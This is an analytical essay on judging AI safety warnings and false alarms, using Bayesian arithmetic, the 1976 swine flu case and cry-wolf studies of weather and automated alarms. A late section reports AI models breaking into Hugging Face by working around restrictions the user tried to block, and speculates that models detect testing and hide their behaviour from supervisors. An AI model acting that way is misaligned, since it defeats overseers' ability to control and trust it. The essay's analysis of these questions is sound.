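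*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal, argues that critics should examine the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. This advice is also useful to people who give warnings. Suppose safety staff say that a model will find unknown flaws in software, that criminals will get access to the model, and that defenders will be too slow to fix the flaws. Colleagues can test the first claim within weeks, without waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

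When a warning doesn't give a date, a probability or a definite harm, as with OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, colleagues can call it false after a quiet year, and its author can call it true after any bad news. Neither verdict is fair. The author deserves criticism for being vague, but nobody has shown that the danger was imaginary.

### Suspicion of motive

People who distrust the source of a warning can reject it on the day it appears. When the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and outside testing in September 2026, President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported a milder suspicion among experts and former government evaluators that the companies wanted public favour and a role in writing their own rules, shortly before selling shares to the public.

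One version of the accusation is that fear brings in money. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that talk of AI's unprecedented power inspires awe that attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give some companies longer to collect profits before they go public. Another version is that talk of distant dangers distracts from present ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that the renewed talk of existential risk was pushing aside present risks, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. A third is regulatory capture, in which big companies obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes this charge, but concedes that most of the people it attacks sincerely believe in the danger.

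The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) compared the companies' warnings with their actions. Within about two weeks in June, both companies proposed ways to slow AI development and filed confidentially to go public, and Anthropic also released its most capable public model so far. The article observed that companies give up nothing by issuing warnings, while launches and listings are real commitments. It acknowledged that the companies might sincerely want limits that also bind their competitors. The objection weakened in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models.

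In October 2026 Alexander replied to the accusers on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called all of these stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons:

- Experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also lists people who left AI companies and then warned, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.
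- The executives were worried before they had AI companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.
- As corporate plots, the alleged schemes would be "incredibly dumb".

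The first two points are good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear for a share sale. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that executives chose the timing and the remedy to suit their companies, because an executive can have believed in a danger since 2013 and still do that. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, takes the danger seriously but finds it convenient that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed on a remedy within days of Coxon's resignation. Alexander's evidence also concerns AI in general, so it can't show whether a warning about a particular model was accurate.

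Safety staff usually have less to gain from a warning than their employer does, because a delay makes them unpopular with colleagues. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that labs discourage employees from talking about existential risk, which would be odd if the fear were marketing. This is only partly convincing, since a company that used fear as marketing might still want only its chief executive to talk about it.

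A lab's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the danger exists. A lab that stands to gain from a warning may still be right, and its interest is a good reason to let outsiders test the model.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

An American vaccination campaign received almost all of these verdicts. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories identified a swine virus that resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirteen soldiers fell seriously ill, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught the virus. Nobody knew whether it would spread. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme on March 24.

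Vaccinations began on October 1, although no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks. It led to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in roughly one in every 100,000 recipients. The government suspended the programme in December, and no pandemic came. An article in the New York Times called the affair a fiasco, and the next administration removed Sencer from his job. Many people also blame the episode for later distrust of vaccines, which is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes.

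The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm because the danger did not exist. Vaccination didn't prevent a pandemic, since the virus had stopped spreading months before the first injection. The warning wasn't just early either, because the 2009 swine flu pandemic came from a different virus. Some critics suspected that President Ford, who faced an election that November, wanted to look decisive, but leading scientists had given him the same advice as CDC director David Sencer.

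Whether the officials acted reasonably is a separate question. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised them for deciding more than they had to in March. They could have ordered the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone, though they feared that flu would spread too fast for that. Neustadt and Fineberg also faulted them for not setting out the uncertainties in a way that would have prompted them to reconsider. Thirty years later Sencer still maintained that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. His argument supports making the vaccine in the spring better than it supports starting injections in October, when officials had another six months of evidence and the plan had hardly changed.

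### Sorting a past warning

The following questions, taken in order, separate the cases:

1. **What did the warner predict at the time?** Look for a harm, a system, a period and a probability. If the warning is too vague to compare with events, it is untestable, and nobody can fairly call it true or false.
2. **Did the harm happen?** If the system in question caused it, the warning was correct. If a later system caused it in the way the warner described, the warning was early. If the period has not ended, the verdict has to wait.
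3. **Did anyone take precautions?** If so, look for evidence of the danger apart from the quiet outcome, such as a fault in the code or a failure where nobody took the precaution. With such evidence, the danger was real and the precautions probably helped. Without it, the case stays open unless something else shows that the danger was absent, as the disappearance of the Fort Dix virus did.
4. **Was the warning reasonable when the warner gave it?** If the danger was absent, the warning was a false alarm. It was still sound if the stated probability fitted the evidence of the time and the precaution was worth its cost at those odds.
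5. **Did the warner believe it?** Call a warning dishonest only on evidence that they did not. A financial interest is not enough.

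## How much trust a false alarm should cost

A false alarm can come from good judgement, so colleagues should not stop trusting someone just because they raised one. But if false alarms never reduced trust, staff could raise them without limit. How much trust someone should lose depends on how likely they said the danger was, how often they have correctly cleared other models, and how closely the next model resembles the last. Arithmetic with invented figures can show how large each effect should be, though people don't always revise their trust this way.

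### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a company can take a precaution, such as delaying a release, that costs C. If the danger is real, the precaution avoids a loss of L. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution avoids an expected loss of p × L, and it is worth taking when that is more than C. Dividing by L gives the action threshold:

p > C / L

L covers only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If a delay costs $5 million and would prevent half of a $200 million harm, L is $100 million, and the delay is worthwhile if the danger is more than 5 percent likely.

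Suppose that, for the villagers in the fable, losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted night. Turning out is then worthwhile if the chance of a wolf is at least 1 percent. If they answer a hundred alarms and one of the wolves is real, they lose a hundred nights and save a flock worth a hundred nights, so they break even. They can therefore tolerate up to ninety-nine false alarms for each wolf. Anyone who treats a single false alarm as a disgrace is in effect asking the boy to be nearly certain before he shouts.

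The amount of evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on the precaution as well as the danger. Extra monitoring is usually less burdensome than cancelling a release, so it takes less evidence to justify. The same test result can therefore support monitoring but not cancellation. A researcher who asks only for monitoring makes a weaker claim than one who wants the release cancelled, and should lose less trust if the danger turns out to be absent.

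Staff who expect to lose influence over a false alarm will set a higher threshold for giving a warning. Suppose they lose influence worth K with each false alarm. A warning is then worth giving only if p × L is more than C + (1 − p) × K, which raises the threshold to (C + K) / (L + K). If C is 1, L is 100 and K is 4, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. Staff would then keep quiet about a danger they put at 3 percent, even though the company would want to act on it.

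All of this needs a value for p, and some people doubt that one exists. The technology newsletter Big Technology argued in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable". It wrote that lab employees who put the risk at 10 percent or more are guessing, and that the percentage only makes the guess look mathematical.

For human extinction this is a serious objection. L is so large that the threshold might be one in a million or less, and nobody can tell a danger of one in a million from one of one in a billion, so whether the rule supports the precaution depends on a guess. Warnings about a particular model are easier to handle. Testers can run the model hundreds of times and count how often it breaks a restriction, though they still have to estimate what would follow if it did so outside the lab. A rough range is also often enough. If the threshold is 1 percent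 and everyone's estimate lies between 3 and 30 percent, they can take the precaution without agreeing on a number. A company that releases the model without estimating p is still acting as if p were below the threshold.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even good testers will mostly raise false alarms if dangerous models are rare, just as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector would mostly flag people's own posts if machine-written ones were rare. Suppose that 2 percent of models are dangerous, and that safety staff flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would get these results:

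| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| **Passed** | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct. If the cases are independent, staff as good as these have about a 43 percent chance that their first five alarms are all false. They flag about five in every 43 models, so by their fifth alarm they will have passed nearly 40 others.

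Their alarms are still useful. A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2 percent to about 16 percent, and a pass lowers it to about 0.2 percent. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent from a dangerous model is more than about six and a half times the cost of the precaution.

Flagging fewer safe models would improve the staff's reputation far more than catching more dangerous ones. If the staff caught every dangerous model but still flagged 10 percent of the safe ones, 17 percent of their alarms would be correct. If they caught 90 percent, as before, and flagged only 1 percent of the safe ones, 65 percent would be correct. Better tests might achieve this. Demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm is easier, but it lets more dangerous models through.

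Nobody knows what share of real models is dangerous, and that share will probably change as models improve. The lower it is, the more false alarms even excellent staff will raise for each correct one. Colleagues therefore can't judge safety staff by the proportion of their alarms that prove correct without some idea of how rare dangerous models are.

### One false alarm and four silences

Colleagues also rarely know how good the safety staff are, and have to infer it from their record. Suppose a warner is either discerning and flags 10 percent of safe models, or indiscriminate and flags half of them. Colleagues start out 70 percent confident that their warner is discerning. Then the warner flags a model that turns out to be safe.

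Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by how likely the event would be if that possibility were true. For the discerning warner this gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and for the indiscriminate one 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total is 0.22, and 0.07 is 32 percent of it, so the colleagues' confidence that the warner is discerning should fall from 70 to 32 percent. The fall is steep for one mistake because an indiscriminate warner is five times as likely to make it.

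Now suppose the warner looks at four more safe models and correctly raises no alarm about any of them.

| Record so far | Confidence that the warner is discerning |
|---|---|
| No cases yet | 70% |
| One false alarm | 32% |
| One false alarm, one correct silence | 46% |
| One false alarm, two correct silences | 60% |
| One false alarm, three correct silences | 73% |
| One false alarm, four correct silences | 83% |

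A discerning warner stays silent on 90 percent of safe models and an indiscriminate one stays silent on 50 percent, so each correct silence is evidence that the warner is discerning. Three correct silences more than offset the false alarm.

A colleague who remembers the false alarm but forgets the models the warner correctly passed will still put the chance that the warner is discerning at 32 percent. Over 50 safe models, a discerning warner will raise about five false alarms and correctly pass about 45. Anyone who looks at the whole record should be almost certain that the warner is discerning, but a colleague who counts only the five alarms will put the chance below 0.1 percent. If colleagues keep no record of the passes, a discerning warner's reputation will get worse the longer they work.

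Staying silent should earn a tester only limited trust, though, because someone who approves every model without looking will also go a long time without raising a false alarm. If 2 percent of models are dangerous, this person has a 36 percent chance of approving 50 models without approving a dangerous one. To tell this person from a careful tester, colleagues need to see how each handles a dangerous model.

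In the example, a warning is a flat claim that a model is dangerous. When staff give a probability instead, the lower it is, the less a false alarm should reduce trust in them. Suppose colleagues think a warner's probabilities are either accurate or ten times too high, and are 70 percent confident that they are accurate. If the warner puts a danger at 90 percent and it proves absent, that confidence should fall to 20 percent. If the warner said 10 percent, it should fall only to 68 percent, because the danger would probably have been absent either way. Nine such false alarms in a row would lower it from 70 percent to about 50 percent.

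Lost trust should change a decision only if it moves the probability of danger across the company's threshold for acting. Suppose that 2 percent of models are dangerous, as before, and that even an indiscriminate warner flags 90 percent of those. When colleagues are 70 percent confident that the warner is discerning, a new alarm means a 7.7 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If a false alarm has cut their confidence to 32 percent, a new alarm means a 4.7 percent chance. A company with a threshold of 5 percent should now ignore the alarm, but one with a threshold of 1 percent should still act on it. The second company should take the precaution even when nobody has warned, because 2 percent of all models are dangerous. It needs safety staff mainly to identify the models that are safe enough not to need the precaution.

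### Doubts about motive

These examples assume that the warner is honest but may lack skill. Economists first worked out the theory for the opposite worry, that someone may be dishonest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analysed how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are unknown. Because declaring good motives doesn't prove them, people in Sobel's models become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or by being useful in other ways.

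A person with bad motives also has reason to be reliable for a while, and then to exploit the reputation this earns. A long record of accurate warnings about small matters is therefore an imperfect guarantee that the warning with the most at stake is honest, because deceit would gain the most there. People who expect to work together for years have a reason to stay honest even without a binding contract. Someone about to leave has less reason, so the theory suggests being more careful with their warnings.

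There is some reason to suspect the motives of employees who warn the public as they resign. Big Technology points out that they can look forward to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose AI, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Many also give up well-paid work, so it is often inaccurate to say they are cashing in. There is less reason to suspect staff who stay, since they will have to face the same colleagues when the next model comes up.

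*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's theory to people whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so investors can't be sure that a wrong announcement was a lie. A dishonest guru can exploit this doubt to manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

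Tests of AI models are unreliable, so a false alarm is weak evidence of bad faith. Judging false alarms this way protects honest staff, but it would also protect a researcher who exaggerated on purpose. The best defence against deliberate exaggeration is for staff to share the test results along with the warning, so that colleagues can check the evidence without deciding whether they trust the person who raised it.

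### What carries over to a stronger model

A false alarm can be evidence that the warner flags too many models. It can also be evidence that the models are less dangerous than people thought. It is easy to confuse the two. The uneventful release of the full GPT-2 was evidence that text generators of that size did little damage, and it would have been equally good evidence if OpenAI had never warned anyone. But if a tester raised a false alarm because a test network was too simple, colleagues learn that the test was poor and learn very little about what models can do.

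The distinction affects how seriously colleagues should take the next alarm. In the base-rate example, a model flagged by good staff has about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. If colleagues decide that only 1 percent of such models are dangerous, rather than 2 percent, their estimate for a flagged model falls to 8 percent. If they keep the 2 percent figure but decide that the staff flag half of all safe models, it falls to 3.5 percent. If they draw both conclusions, it falls to 1.8 percent, slightly below the 2 percent they started with before any warning. One false alarm is seldom enough evidence to justify so large a drop.

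Neither conclusion applies in full to a much stronger model. The earlier models may have been harmless only because they weren't capable of the harm, and a stronger model may be. According to *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, weak AI systems will have a strange mix of skills above and below human level, while strong ones will fall well outside the human range. One reason it gives is that connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. If the essay is right, we would learn little about a strong model even from a hundred harmless weak ones. We can't yet confirm its prediction about strong systems from experience, but the uneven skills of weak ones already make comparisons between models unreliable.

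A tester's record also transfers imperfectly to stronger models. It comes from tests designed for weaker models, and a stronger model may do things those tests don't measure, or may notice it is being tested and behave better. So someone who flagged too many weak models could easily flag too few strong ones. For the same reason, an excellent record with weak models is less reassuring when staff say a strong one is safe. One simple way to allow for this is to count each old case as only part of a case. If colleagues count the false alarm in the example as half a case, their confidence in the warner falls from 70 percent to 51 percent instead of 32 percent.

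Old cases should keep less weight the faster models change, so people who think progress is gradual want to give them more. Joshua Saxe, who worked on language models and security at Meta from 2022 to 2026, wrote in August 2025 that GPT-5 marked the end of a period in which major releases brought big technological surprises. He expected smaller gains in ability and very fast adoption. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* makes a similar argument about a model that Anthropic had kept private. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known cybersecurity test, against 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, which the article describes as solid incremental progress rather than a nightmarish leap. If that is right, experience with Opus 4.6 is a good guide to Mythos.

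The same scores also mean that Mythos failed about half as many of the tasks. Whether that makes it much more dangerous depends on which tasks they were, and a percentage can't show that. Less than a year after Saxe's post, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and soon afterwards OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking. Gradual progress can still make a model able to do something dangerous that earlier models couldn't. Anyone citing an old false alarm against a new warning should therefore first ask what kept the earlier model harmless and whether the new one has the same limitation.

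### Errors that always run the same way

A low action threshold excuses many false alarms, because a precaution can be justified even when the danger is unlikely, but it doesn't excuse overestimating how likely the danger is. Suppose a researcher repeatedly puts the chance of separate dangers at one in ten. If the estimates are right, ten warnings in a row will come to nothing about 35 percent of the time, so a run of ten false alarms is only weak evidence that the estimates are wrong. A run of 30 would happen only 4 percent of the time, and a run of 50 about 0.5 percent. By then the most likely explanation is that the estimates are too high.

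If forecasts of AI danger keep turning out too early or too severe, the theory behind them is probably at fault, just as a bathroom scale that always reads too high has been set wrongly. Errors in both directions would suggest only imprecision, but consistent overestimates are a mistake that shouldn't be praised as caution. They are a good reason to discount later warnings, even about much stronger models, because a faulty theory, unlike bad luck, keeps producing false alarms until somebody corrects it. Jack Clark's verdict on forecasts like the one about GPT-2 supports this view.

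Saxe suggests that the fault might lie in what he calls the technocentric view, common in AI safety, that the model is the central source of risk. He argued against this view in May 2026. A month earlier he had written that exploits, methods of using a security flaw, do not cause cyberattacks. In January he had observed that companies were exposing themselves to attacks on their AI agents absurdly fast, but that the attackers had not yet turned up. A tester can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a crime wave also requires criminals who want to use the model and would gain from it. Warnings that ignore whether such criminals exist will repeatedly overestimate the harm, even as models become more capable.

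Other critics think that people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings make useful safety work harder. These critics accept that governments prepare too little for pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that AI can make both worse. Their position weakens the argument that the warnings are credible because many researchers agree with them. If a hundred sincere researchers learned the same theory from one another, they probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately.

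*Red teaming existential risk from AI* gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anyone's record. Forecasters usually start with the base rate, how often something has happened before, and the base rate of human extinction is zero. The essay concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there, while acknowledging that the past is only a limited guide to the future.

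The essay's starting point is too low if taken literally, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. The historical record also could not have been different, since people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived. A long history without extinction is still decent evidence that ordinary hazards rarely kill everyone, but it includes no period in which people lived alongside machines more capable than themselves. That history is a fair reason to start with a low probability and to demand good evidence.

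### Replies to the case for discounting

A list of past warnings can't show that safety staff always err towards alarm. People who make this claim usually point out that every mistake on such a list is a false alarm, but the list can't contain any other kind of mistake, because staff give no warning about a danger they overlook. A team that missed as many dangers as it imagined would produce the same kind of list. Finding out whether safety staff lean towards alarm requires counting the misses as well, and OpenAI found several when it went through its records in September 2026.

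This reply doesn't work for a forecaster who gives probabilities. If someone has put 50 separate dangers at one in ten and none has appeared, the estimates look too high, even if the same person missed many other dangers. But few people who give warnings have been that specific, so it is hard to tell whether they make a consistent error.

Some long-standing predictions have also begun to come true, as Mowshowitz argued in *AI #178*, published in July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI presented the attack largely as a failure of infrastructure, to be solved with more secure environments and better supervision. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI needed both, but thought the real problem was that training had produced models that try to complete a task even by methods they know the user doesn't want and has tried to block. Writers on the online forum LessWrong had long worried about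 exactly this. He argued that more supervision would not be enough, because the models were not yet trying very hard to hide what they did, and later ones would.

OpenAI's explanation and his are compatible, since the models had to attempt the escape and the barriers had to fail. The attack is good evidence for the prediction that capable systems will work around restrictions to reach a goal. It is much weaker evidence of how bad the results will be, and nobody has yet confirmed that later models will hide their behaviour better. Big Technology takes a similar middle position. It calls the fear of extinction speculation, but describes the Hugging Face attack as a glimpse of the behaviour people fear and says it would be unwise to dismiss the fear completely.

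Colleagues should therefore discount only the kinds of claims a researcher has gotten wrong before. If a researcher has correctly described what several models could do but has overestimated each time how quickly criminals would use them, colleagues have good reason to doubt the next forecast about criminals, but not the next finding that a model can break out of its test environment, which they can check by running the test again themselves.

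## What studies of repeated false alarms found

People may lose more or less trust after a false alarm than the odds justify. Researchers have looked for a cry-wolf effect among students playing for small prizes, households in the path of storms, and nurses on hospital wards. Historians have asked whether the effect helps explain why Israel was surprised by the 1973 war. Laboratory experiments usually find it. Surveys after hurricanes and tornadoes have produced mixed results, partly because researchers counted false alarms in different ways.

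### Experiments in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments and described them in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon get a painful electric shock, let them wait, cancelled the shock, and then threatened them again. After just one cancelled threat, their bodies reacted less to the second, for example with a smaller change in heart rate. But the volunteers had nothing to decide, so the experiments did not show whether people who react less to a warning are also less likely to act on it, for example by leaving a building when a fire alarm sounds.

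LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, report an experiment that LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, evidently describes in more detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Every night a computer aid advised them whether to salt. The researchers varied how readily it recommended salting, which gave four groups with different rates of false alarms. A fifth group got a forecast but no advice.

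| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Compliance | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the aid no more often than they would have without seeing its advice. The aid that raised the most false alarms had little influence, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but the aid that raised the fewest had none. That aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and on 30 nights it advised against salting when salting was worth the money, so students were often right to ignore it. They still gave it the highest trust rating, which suggests that people can say they trust an aid that rarely raises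 alarms without following its advice.

Some students also saw the probability of freezing beside the advice. When the aid used the correct threshold of 20 percent, showing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991. The lowest possible expected cost was $920. Among students who saw no probability, trust, compliance and cost did not differ significantly between the group with 60 percent false alarms and the group with 64 percent.

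An earlier experiment in the dissertation used almost the same task. Nearly 60 percent of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms, but following them would still have saved money over the whole game. On average, students followed the aid for three nights before abandoning it. Explaining how it worked, and that following it would pay in the long run, made no difference.

The four false-alarm rates in the later experiment all lay between 53 and 68 percent, so it can't show what would happen if a rate rose from 10 percent to 50. The narrow range also helps explain why people cite the experiment as evidence both for and against a false-alarm effect. LeClerc presented it as the first controlled demonstration of the effect in weather decisions. A later survey paper lists it among studies that found no effect, because a small reduction in false alarms had not improved compliance.

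Other experiments support the idea that people adjust their response to an alarm's record without ignoring the alarm entirely. Bliss (1995) found that people respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they think a real danger is. If they think six alarms in ten are real, they answer about six in ten. This is a poor rule when leaving one alarm unanswered can do far more harm than answering ten. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment with a similar trade-off between a small loss and a large one, found that recommendations to take a precaution were especially vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect when given without a probability, because they sounded too certain. Adding a probability to the recommendation worked better.

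### Hurricanes that turned away

Officials evacuated the South Carolina coast for Hurricane Bertha in the summer of 1996 and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether residents responded differently the second time. Their study is now commonly cited as evidence that false alarms do not affect how people respond to later warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists it among several studies that found no significant difference in later decisions. Dow (1998), however, told an online audience that repeated false alarms do reduce the credibility of warnings, though very little research had directly studied their effect on evacuation.

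Dow and Cutter's work suggests one reason. According to LeClerc, they found that people who might have to evacuate wanted to judge the danger to their own household and felt that official warnings did not take their situation into account. A past false alarm gives residents who decide this way less reason to respond differently next time. LeClerc also cites Baker's (1991) analysis of hurricane evacuations, which suggests that most people who leave home unnecessarily will leave again in a later emergency. This is striking because evacuating is much harder on a family than spending a few minutes in the basement.

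It is also debatable whether Bertha and Fran were false alarms. Both hurricanes were real, and residents could watch them approach on television and then see the damage one state to the north. A close call like this gives people evidence of the danger that doesn't depend on trusting whoever warned them. But it doesn't always make them more careful. In experiments published in 2011 and 2012, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and a colleague found that people tend to take more precautions if they remember a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they remember it as a disaster that didn't happen.

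### Tornado warnings

The United States National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three in four warnings are false by this measure. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can compare people who live with many false alarms to people who live with fewer.

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from deaths and injuries, which are what warnings are meant to prevent and don't depend on anyone's memory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the country between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share,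 a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. But they had no record of what the victims did. They inferred that people had ignored warnings, and an unmeasured difference between areas could have produced some of the result.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado alarms, and asked whether they had taken any protective action. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done so. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. They urged significant caution about this result. Their response rate was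 only 11 percent. More importantly, the 804 people lived in only 17 places, each with a single false-alarm rate, so any other difference between those places could have influenced the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used a larger sample but found no link between the actual rate of false alarms and whether people had acted on a warning. The researchers surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and used postal codes to match each person with their county's warnings over the previous five years. The result is weaker evidence against a link than the sample size suggests, because the average county had had only about 13 warnings, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A rate based on so few warnings is a rough measure of what residents had experienced, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

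Both surveys also asked people how common they thought false alarms were, and these answers produced another set of results.

| Study | Sample | Where the actual rate was higher | Where people thought the rate was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people in 17 places | Less protective action | No clear difference |
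| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people in 12 states | No clear difference | Slightly more protective action |

Other surveys had equally mixed results. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust weakened people's intention to respond. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that students in Nebraska who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. Lindell and others (2016) found a very weak link between past false alarms and people's expectations of seeking shelter, one that could have been due to chance.

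Researchers still disagree, and forecasters have had contradictory advice. Lim and colleagues recommend that a forecaster who is unsure should issue the warning, since false alarms don't clearly make the public complacent. The National Weather Service has done the opposite in recent years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that forecasters had adopted a higher threshold for warning, which meant fewer false alarms but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had calculated in their 2009 study that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so the Weather Service could not save lives simply by improving one at the expense of the other.

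### Why actual and perceived rates give different results

People who live with tornado warnings tend to underestimate how many are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated on average that 39 percent of warnings were false, but the actual figure in their counties was about 87 percent. People in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates. In the telephone survey, 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas.

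Residents may not learn that a warning was false, because the National Weather Service announces warnings widely but does not announce afterwards that they were false. Residents also mean different things by "false alarm." When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. About 7 percent thought of a test or a faulty siren, and 2 percent denied that false alarms exist. A family that hears a siren and then loses part of its roof to ordinary wind may well remember the warning as correct, even though the Weather Service records it as false.

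Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer, even after controlling for the county's actual false alarm rate. This could mean that trust makes people forgive errors, or that people who notice fewer errors trust forecasters more. If the first explanation is right, a survey that asks people to estimate the false alarm rate partly measures how much they already trust the forecaster.

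Acting on warnings may make people remember more false alarms, which could explain why those who perceived more false alarms took more action. Someone who goes to the basement at every siren has more reason to remember the times when nothing came. Another possible explanation is that some people favour high numbers and agreeable answers throughout a survey. Lim and colleagues found that people who rated warnings as more accurate were also more likely to report taking action, and that ratings of accuracy and of false alarms were almost unrelated. If people had understood the two questions as the researchers did, those who gave a high answer to one should mostly have given a low answer to the other.

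It is harder to explain how the actual false alarm rate could change behaviour if people don't perceive it. Residents might form a habit of staying put without keeping track of how many warnings were false, or copy neighbours and broadcasters who have stopped reacting. Or the rate may be a proxy for something else, such as the kind of storm a county gets. The tornado studies can reasonably be read as showing a moderate cry-wolf effect in places with many false alarms, mainly because of the casualty figures. The evidence that people consciously trust a forecaster less because of past mistakes is much weaker.

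People's predictions of their own behavior are even weaker evidence. After a false alarm, 58 percent of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44 percent said they would be more critical of them and 38 percent said they would second-guess them. Many people evidently agreed with conflicting statements. Respondents also reported relief and gratitude when no tornado came, and no more anger than during the warning.

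### Alarms from machines

People who work with alarms all day can count them better than householders can. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a study of 32 students who did a tracking task on a screen while an automated aid monitored another part of the system for faults. Researchers in this field use "compliance" to mean acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" to mean carrying on with other work when it is silent.

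Dixon and colleagues found that missed faults mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students working with an over-sensitive aid ignored its alarms more and checked for faults more when it was quiet. Their overall performance suffered more than that of students whose aid missed faults. Rice and McCarley (2011) later reported the same pattern. In theory, misses should reduce only reliance and false alarms only compliance, since an over-sensitive aid's silence is still good evidence that nothing is wrong. People seem to conclude from false alarms that an aid is generally bad, rather than just too sensitive.

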